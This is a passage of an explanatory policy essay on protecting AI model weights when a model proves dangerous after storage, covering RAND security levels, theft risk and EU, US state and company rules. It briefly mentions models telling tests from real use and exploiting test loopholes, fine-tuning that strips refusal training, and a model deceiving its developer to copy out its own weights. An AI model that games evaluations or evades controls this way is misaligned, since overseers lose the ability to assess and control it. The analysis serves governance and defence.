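# Securing AI model weights after the model proves dangerous: deadlines, log audits and the presumption of a leak

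## What happens when a model proves too dangerous for the way its weights were stored?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have trillions of them. The model consists of these weights and a fairly short program for doing arithmetic with them. Frontier AI companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access through a website or an API. How heavily they guard the files depends on what they believe the model can do. Their safety policies, and now some laws, tie stronger security to more dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

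That arrangement works only if the developer knows what the model can do when deciding how to store its weights. But a developer can train a model, keep it under ordinary commercial security for months, and only then find that it has crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a law or policy calls for stronger protection. The weights then have less protection than required, and in hindsight they had too little from the start. It is unsettled what the law can require at that point, and no known statute addresses the case.

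### What a thief gets, and keeps

Anyone who copies the weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

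A thief can run a stolen model without most of the developer's safeguards. Some of these safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. They include classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), identity checks, monitoring and the power to close an account. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights but different external safeguards. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have the weights of Mythos 5.

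Other safeguards are inside the weights, because developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A stolen copy keeps these safeguards, but they can be removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how people remove them from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, by training the models a little further on harmful examples until they stop refusing. The same could be done to a stolen model, which would also, on average, be more capable than anything available for download.

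The developer also cannot take back a stolen copy of the weights. A stolen password, by contrast, becomes worthless once its owner changes it, because it only gives access to a system the owner controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident at Anthropic in April 2026 that followed the password pattern. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the code that gives a program access to the company's models, and used it to reach Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody had taken weights.

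If the contractors had left with the weights, those 90 minutes would have achieved nothing, because someone who has a copy no longer needs access to the developer's systems. Deleting the original or training a successor does not affect the copy. Websites that host model files can remove them, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can find the files elsewhere or keep them on a private disk. A stolen copy becomes less important only as everyone else catches up, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

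### How a danger comes to light late

A model's weights do not change in storage, but how much people can get out of them does, and so does how much people know about what the model can do.

Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a developer can test a finished model only once it exists, and by then the weights are already on a disk. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Other tests have become too easy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register increases in capability.

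A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. A developer can let it use more computing power on each answer to work through intermediate steps, which alone has brought large improvements in mathematics, software engineering and science. Better prompts and tools can do the same. A test in February that gave the model a bare prompt and no tools may therefore have understated what the same weights could do in September, even if it was conducted honestly.

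Further training reveals more of a model's dangerous capabilities. Companies fine-tune versions of a model on hazardous material, such as biological data, to find out the most an attacker could get it to do. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists such versions among the models that developers run internally, and warns that some internal variants may never go through a dangerous-capability evaluation. A worrying result in a fine-tuned variant is also evidence that the original is dangerous, because a thief who has the original could do the same training.

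A developer may never establish clearly that a model is dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because, Axios reported, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a policy based on the same principle, under which the stricter standard applies when a model reaches a threshold and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Under such a rule, the stricter standard applies from the day the developer can no longer say that the model is safe to store as before.

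Something close to this has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in early April 2026 the company judged its exposure to be growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic does not say that the security of Mythos's weights had been below the level its own policy required, so the case is not an exact match, but it shows a leading developer hurriedly raising security around a model it already had.

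### RAND's five security levels

Judging whether security was too weak requires a scale, and the usual one comes from RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It defines each security level by the class of attacker that the level should defeat, and lists the measures it considers the minimum for doing so. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

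| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyists, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person |
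| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attackers. For SL5, it requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so. In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

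The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a model stored under ordinary security. SL2 measures are not designed to stop insiders, such as an employee with a grudge or one paid by an outsider, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

Attackers also become more capable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, measures that held off RAND's second class of attacker in 2024 may not hold off the same people now, and a developer can fall on RAND's scale even if its security stays the same.

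### Where frontier developers stand

No public body certifies these levels, so the available ratings are judgements, mostly by outsiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the latest source, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights (an egress limit), but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

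A year earlier, estimated security was about half a level to a level lower. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of an industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states such things publicly. There is even less evidence about individual companies. AI Lab Watch, which scrutinises developers' safety commitments, read OpenAI's stated measures as SL2 or slightly better. An undated assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. Neither assessment shows what level those companies have reached at the end of 2026.

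Anthropic's description of its own security suggests that an unqualified "SL3" rating may be too high. Its protections are designed against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says they do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a major hardening of its internal systems, and says the company cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5, the top of the scale.

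Late discovery is therefore a problem for careful developers too. On these estimates, if a model turns out to need SL4, no company could have stored it properly on the first day.

### The exposure window and the interim period

When a developer discovers late that a model is dangerous, its weights are too weakly guarded during two periods, one before the discovery and one after it. The two periods need different remedies, and a hypothetical example with fixed figures helps distinguish them.

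A developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters. It stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights fill 2 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. On 1 February it stores the finished weights for the first time, under SL2. On 1 September its testers establish that the model is dangerous and needs a protection level higher than SL2. The developer starts hardening (raising the security of weights already in storage or in use) and reaches the required level on 30 November.

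The exposure window runs for 212 days, from 1 February to 1 September. It is over by the time anyone knows that it matters, so no spending or legal deadline can shorten it. The developer can only try to find out what happened during it, mainly from whatever access records survive.

The interim period runs from 1 September to 30 November, another 90 days. The developer can still shorten it by working faster or by taking the weights out of use until the work is done. But the weights spend 302 days below the required level, and 70 per cent of those days pass before any deadline could start to run. If the developer halved the interim period to 45 days, the total would fall by only 15 per cent.

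Some days are probably riskier than others, which a simple count of days ignores. During the exposure window the model looked like any other commercial model, and an attacker had only commercial reasons to want it. After 1 September the developer knows the file is dangerous. If that becomes widely known, the model may attract more determined attackers during the interim period than it did in spring. But the developer can now watch its systems closely, which it had no particular reason to do in March.

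Weights stolen during the exposure window are dangerous even if the thief did not know it at the time. Someone who copied them in March to save on training costs still has them in September, and can discover the danger as the developer did, through better prompting or a little more training.

### The public record on theft

How worrying the exposure window is depends partly on how often model weights are stolen. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. A brief search of public reporting up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case since, but that is far from showing that there was none.

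RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was a language model from Meta in 2023, and the second was one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A leak need not involve a break-in, but the distinction matters little to a developer wondering who has its weights.

Other incidents came close but did not involve access to the weights. The contractors of April 2026 used a model but did not copy it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them to copy its abilities. Better storage does nothing against distillation, because it requires only the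 model's answers, but it does show that well-funded organisations want the abilities the weights contain.

How reassuring the lack of known thefts is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability that someone has stolen a given model is 10 per cent. Hearing of no theft would lower that probability to about 1 per cent if nine in ten thefts became public, but only to about 8 per cent if two in ten did. In general, if the prior probability is *p* and the chance that a theft becomes public is *d*, the probability of an undisclosed theft given no reported theft is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

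*d* is probably low for the most capable attackers. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to announce the theft, and a developer that suspected a loss might not be able to prove it. Leakers, by contrast, put the files online, and the world finds out within days. Both cases on RAND's list are of this kind. The absence of a reported leak is therefore decent evidence that nobody has published a model's weights, but very poor evidence that no intelligence service has them.

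## What do current laws and company policies require when a model outgrows its security?

On 1 September the developer in the example learns that its model needs stronger protection than SL2. Several current laws and policies would push it to upgrade, some directly and some by holding it to its published promises. None specifies how many days the upgrade may take, and none requires the developer to find out whether anyone copied the weights between February and September.

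Which laws apply depends partly on how much computation training used. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's law starts at 10^26. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the example model uses all of its 2 trillion parameters on every token, it passes the European threshold after about 0.8 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 8 trillion. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so both laws very probably apply to the example model.

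### The European AI Act

The most direct duty comes from Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble lists model theft and accidental leakage among the dangers to consider, and securing the weights among the remedies.

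This duty is ongoing, so it requires upgrades even though it doesn't mention them. Protection that was adequate for the abilities a model was known to have in February can be inadequate for those known in September. The article has no grace period. On a strict reading, the developer is in breach from the day of the discovery, and with hindsight perhaps from 1 February. A milder reading would judge adequacy by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. The Act does not settle which reading applies, and the whole exposure window depends on it.

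The European Commission handles enforcement. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a recalled model's weights stay on the developer's disks, as easy to steal as before. To get the weights better protected, the Commission would rely on its power to request mitigation measures, which it can use only if its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments offered there binding. Article 93 sets no timetable for any of these steps.

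The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties or ignoring a request. It has had that power only since 2 August 2026. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025, which dealt mainly with deadlines for high-risk AI systems, left that date unchanged. If the developer had released its model in spring 2025 and discovered the danger in September 2026, it could argue that it had another eleven months to comply. The extra time therefore goes to older models, which are the most likely to have outdated security.

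### The Code of Practice

The Act does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The experts who chaired its drafting expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under these obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

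In Commitment 6, the signatories promise to protect a model throughout its lifecycle, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The promise therefore covers a stored model that nobody is using. The commitment exempts models weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop, taking into account the "current and expected capabilities" of its models. The word "expected" matters for late discovery. If a developer had good reason in February to think that better prompts and tools would bring out dangerous abilities by autumn, it should have chosen a higher security goal in February, before any test confirmed the danger. Measure 1.1 makes such foresight easier to check afterwards, because each signatory must write down which security measures it would need at each tier of risk and estimate when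 it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. A regulator could compare those forecasts with the security the developer actually had, but the comparison would show nothing wrong if the abilities came as a real surprise.

Measure 6.2 allows signatories to introduce security measures in stages, in line with the growth of a model's capabilities. This suits a developer who tightens security as a model improves during training. It suits the example less well, because the model already has the capability by 1 September and a developer who spends 90 days catching up is behind the stages. The developer's lawyers could still argue that the wording allows the delay.

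Other parts of the Code set out how signatories must act on a danger discovered late. Signatories run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that can include a change in the computing power available for each answer. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires them to update the report when something materially undermines that explanation, for example further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. They must then also repeat the full risk assessment. If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safety or security measures, and assess the risks again before going on.

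Measure 4.2 sets requirements that a developer must meet before it continues developing a model, putting it on the market or using it. A developer that stopped all three on 2 September but left the weights where they were could claim to have complied. It would still have to protect the weights as promised in Commitment 6, which sets no deadline. The updated report is due within "a reasonable amount of time".

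The Code is much more specific about theft. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which expressly includes exfiltration of the weights. It must report even a suspected breach if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident ends.

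All these periods start when the developer becomes aware of something. A developer that never checks its logs may never learn of a theft in March, and so may never have anything to report. One that checks carefully risks having to report a theft to Brussels within five days. The Code partly offsets this incentive not to look by requiring signatories to monitor their systems and, in an appendix, to audit at least every six months who is authorised to access the weights. That audit would reveal that a departed contractor still had access, but not necessarily what the contractor did with it.

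In a recital to the chapter, the European Commission explains that companies should keep records in advance because, by the time they learn of a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". The same reasoning would support a duty to preserve and search access records as soon as a model turns out to be dangerous, but the Code does not impose one. Its five-year retention rule covers documentation of serious incidents, and an ordinary access log does not count as such documentation until someone recognises an incident in it.

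### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly imposes publication requirements. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Weights count as unreleased as long as the developer keeps them to itself, even if customers can use the model through a website.

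The statute sets no minimum standard for those practices, but it requires the developer to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California can therefore enforce a company's promise to meet SL3 for models above some threshold. The law sets no deadline for the upgrade, so the developer has to meet one only if its framework includes it, for example by allowing 60 days.

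SB 53 also allows a developer to make material changes to its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that found on 1 September that it could not meet its own standard could rewrite the standard, explain the change by early October and continue. However, the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework.

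SB 53 covers fewer thefts than the European Code does. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition has four parts, and the one about weights covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Two others also apply only after harm has occurred, either from a catastrophic risk that has materialised or from loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth requires no injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It might cover a model that copied out its own weights by deception, but it would not cover a person who quietly copied them.

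A 24-hour rule also applies when there is imminent danger to life, but only for incidents that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The reporting duty therefore does not cover a silent theft, the kind an intelligence service would prefer.

Suppose the developer finds a record on 15 October showing that 2 terabytes went from its weight server to an unrecognised address in March. The European Code requires it to file a first report by 20 October. SB 53 doesn't require a report at that point, and may never require one unless someone is hurt. This is odd for a law about catastrophic risk, because a warning about a stolen model is most useful before anyone uses the model.

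New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, counted theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that replaced much of the text with language modelled on California's law. The amendments appear to have added California's condition that the theft result in injury. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, against California's 15 days, but this deadline doesn't apply to thefts that fall outside the definition of an incident.

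Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could notice that a model had outgrown its security. But because the audits are yearly, the example developer's 302 days of weak protection could fall entirely between two of them.

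### The federal proposals and the White House accord

No US federal statute sets a security level for model weights. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Three proposals are before Congress, and none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies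 and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Blocking a release helps less with theft than with misuse by customers, because the weights exist from the end of training and can be stolen before release. The liability rule in the SAFE AI draft also fits theft awkwardly, because a criminal who does harm with a stolen model is using it as the criminal intends. Of all these ideas, resident evaluators would probably help most, since they work inside the company and can ask where the weights are and who has had access to them.

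The president has preferred a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. The accord's list of risks includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems on their own, but not theft of the weights.

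The accord expects companies to fix the problems their checks reveal, which could include weak storage around a dangerous model. But Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they could still add one for weights.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for binding law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, although an auditor or an embedded evaluator could examine it. So far, legislators and companies have focused mostly on what a model might do while its developer runs it or its customers use it.

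### Anthropic's rule of 2025: isolate the weights or delete them

The clearest published rule for this situation was Anthropic's, which the company has since withdrawn. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective from 14 May 2025, tied the company's models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security had to protect the weights against most attackers short of states that target the company specifically. It applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

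Under the policy, if a model turned out to need ASL-3 and Anthropic could not provide it at once, the company promised to "act promptly" to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It would begin with interim measures that were quicker or simpler than the full standard but gave the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve these measures, and had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights.

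Meanwhile the company would not train another model of equal or greater capability. It would compare models by "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, and would pause any training run that reached the same level as the model in question. Otherwise it would soon have a second, more valuable set of dangerous weights in inadequate storage.

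In the example, the developer would have moved the weights to an isolated network in early September and deleted every other copy from its ordinary servers. Customers might have lost access until 30 November if the isolated network could not also run the model. The policy required prompt action without setting an exact date, but the choice between equivalent protection and deletion worked rather like a deadline. It did not allow the developer to keep the weights in ordinary storage for three months while engineers built something better.

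Anthropic did not expect to delete a model that had been very expensive to train. It wrote that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", given the interim options. The threat of deletion was still useful because it gave the company a strong reason to prepare an isolated network in advance.

The rule did much less about the exposure window. Under version 2.2, Anthropic retested models, including existing ones, once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated, and aimed to finish within about a month. A model that passed its first assessment on 1 February would have been due for retesting on 1 August, with a result around 1 September, as in the example. A company could have followed the policy fully and still left the weights under the lower standard for seven months.

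Anthropic tried to compensate by requiring a pessimistic first assessment. Testers had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they had to test versions without the training that makes a model refuse. They also had to allow for a thief stealing the model in the following months and improving it. Anthropic admitted that such effects are very difficult to estimate. The policy had no procedure for reviewing the earlier months if the estimate turned out too low. It required plans and exercises for incidents, including a model reaching a capability threshold, where the response was to pause training, and a security incident involving weights. But it did not require the company to look for a security incident when a model reached a threshold.

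Version 2.2 also shows that a developer can close the gap between its security and its standard by lowering the standard. It removed sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights, from the list of attackers ASL-3 had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anthropic's reason, given in the change log of its later policy, was that the biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards for anyone) is a likelier route to that than theft. Anthropic may be right, but people with legitimate access are still the first to consider when asking who could have copied the weights since February.

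### What replaced it

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that under the original policy Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It also says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic, which had pioneered this approach, was moving away from it as those laws were taking effect.

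Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, no longer contains the isolated-network rule, the deletion rule or the general ban on training comparable models. In their place, it has two columns, one listing what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and the other listing what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The difference between the columns can decide whether a late discovery leads to a security upgrade. If a model turns out to be able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends in the industry column that developers make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3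 ones. A developer at ASL-3 that made this discovery on 1 September would already meet the company plan but fall a full level short of the recommendation.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. Its old policy promised to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever anyone else did. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also came to see fixed lists of controls as too rigid, and now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about its risks, and which attackers that argument should cover.

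Competition is a much stronger argument against pausing research than against isolating a model's weights. A six-month pause in training gives a rival six months. Moving one model's weights to an isolated network takes some engineering time and may lose the company some customers. It is useful even if every other company is careless, because a stolen Anthropic model is still dangerous unless the others have already made equally dangerous models easy to get. The old rule combined this easier measure with more burdensome ones, and the rewrite dropped them all.

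Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it might not keep is worth little. If a company wouldn't really delete its best model while its competitors sold theirs, the earlier text offered false comfort, and a policy that separates firm plans from hopes is at least easier to hold the company to. But the plans have also become less firm. Security goals now go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It says it will avoid lowering them simply because it has missed them.

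Some obligations to delay remain, but they apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched them. These obligations would not cover the example model if it was dangerous only because it helped novices make known pathogens.

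The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover the security measures for each model in its scope and any notable departures from the practices an earlier report described. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on model weight security. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. That deadline applies to risks from misalignment and automated research. If Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale could help with biological weapons, it could wait until the next regular report to publish its analysis.

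Two of these provisions could help uncover past security failures. The review of departures from earlier practice would reveal a security control that someone had switched off in May, but not one that worked as described and was too weak for a model that later proved dangerous. For models near the AI-research threshold, Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical development activity and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious insiders. These logs would give a later investigator much more evidence, but the policy does not require a search of old records when a new danger is discovered.

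Anthropic can still do more than it has promised. With version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, and in late November it used that freedom. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company delayed a model's release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports instead that the company delayed the model's training, by at least six weeks. In both accounts, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can change it. The case shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay when no rule compels it. It is weaker evidence that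 a developer would stop offering a model that customers already depend on, because that would take something away from them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet the High standard, and must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified controls that meet the Critical standard.

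A halt is a strong measure against making a more dangerous model, but the weights that prompted it remain in storage. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's old choice between keeping the weights on an isolated network and deleting them. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to disclose the change publicly. Concern about competitors was thus part of OpenAI's policy a year before it reshaped Anthropic's in 2026.

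Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) is the only one of the three to tie each dangerous capability to a RAND security level. It recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that could substantially help people with limited resources cause mass casualties with biological or chemical weapons. The recommendation rises to SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and to SL4 for one that could automate it.

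So the same discovery can have quite different consequences at different companies. If the danger that the testers establish on 1 September is help with biological weapons, the weights, already at SL2, might need no upgrade under DeepMind's framework. Under Anthropic's, they would need ASL-3 protections, which, as Anthropic describes them, are well above SL2. If the danger is instead the automation of AI research, DeepMind's framework calls for security two levels higher, a standard that no frontier developer is known to have reached.

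DeepMind sets no deadline for raising its security. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or further development if the available mitigations are insufficient. Its first framework, from May 2024, was firmer. If mitigations were insufficient, DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or add protocols to ensure that no model reached the critical level without appropriate security. DeepMind, too, makes its adoption of the measures depend partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

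### What the texts leave open about the past

The main laws and policies differ considerably on the interim period. They are more similar on the exposure window, because each starts from what the developer knows now and works forward. The table omits the Illinois law and the bills in Congress.

| Text | Duty to upgrade, and by when | Left open about past exposure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Protection must be "adequate" at all times; no grace period | Whether storage that looked adequate in February becomes a breach in hindsight |
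| EU Code of Practice | Security must match current and expected capabilities, in stages; no fixed date | Whether discovering a danger obliges the developer to search old access records |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | What to do about a theft that has not yet injured anyone |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's, from January 2027 | Apparently the same |
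| White House accord | Voluntary; companies should remedy problems they identify | Whether weak storage in the past is such a problem |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (withdrawn) | Promptly: equivalent interim protection, or deletion | Copies that someone made before the discovery |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | ASL-3 protections or better; further goals are not firm commitments | Whether a Risk Report must estimate the chance of an earlier theft |
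| OpenAI, April 2025 | Controls to match High; a halt to development at Critical | Who could reach the weights before the model's classification changed |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability; no fixed date | How to treat weights that spent months below the recommended level |

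## Can a law impose a new security standard on weights that already exist?

Suppose a legislature filled these gaps with a law passed on 1 October, a month after the example developer discovered the danger. The developer would probably object that it had trained the model in good faith, stored it as the law then allowed, and now faced rules that did not exist in February. Lawyers call a law retroactive when it changes the legal consequences of things people have already done, and American and European courts distrust such laws. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which of three things the law requires.

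### Securing, reporting and punishing

A requirement to secure the weights from 1 October onwards is ordinary regulation. The weights date from February, but the developer still holds them, and someone could steal them tomorrow. Cities require owners of old buildings to fit smoke alarms on the same basis, even if the owners met the building code of the day, because a fire could still happen.

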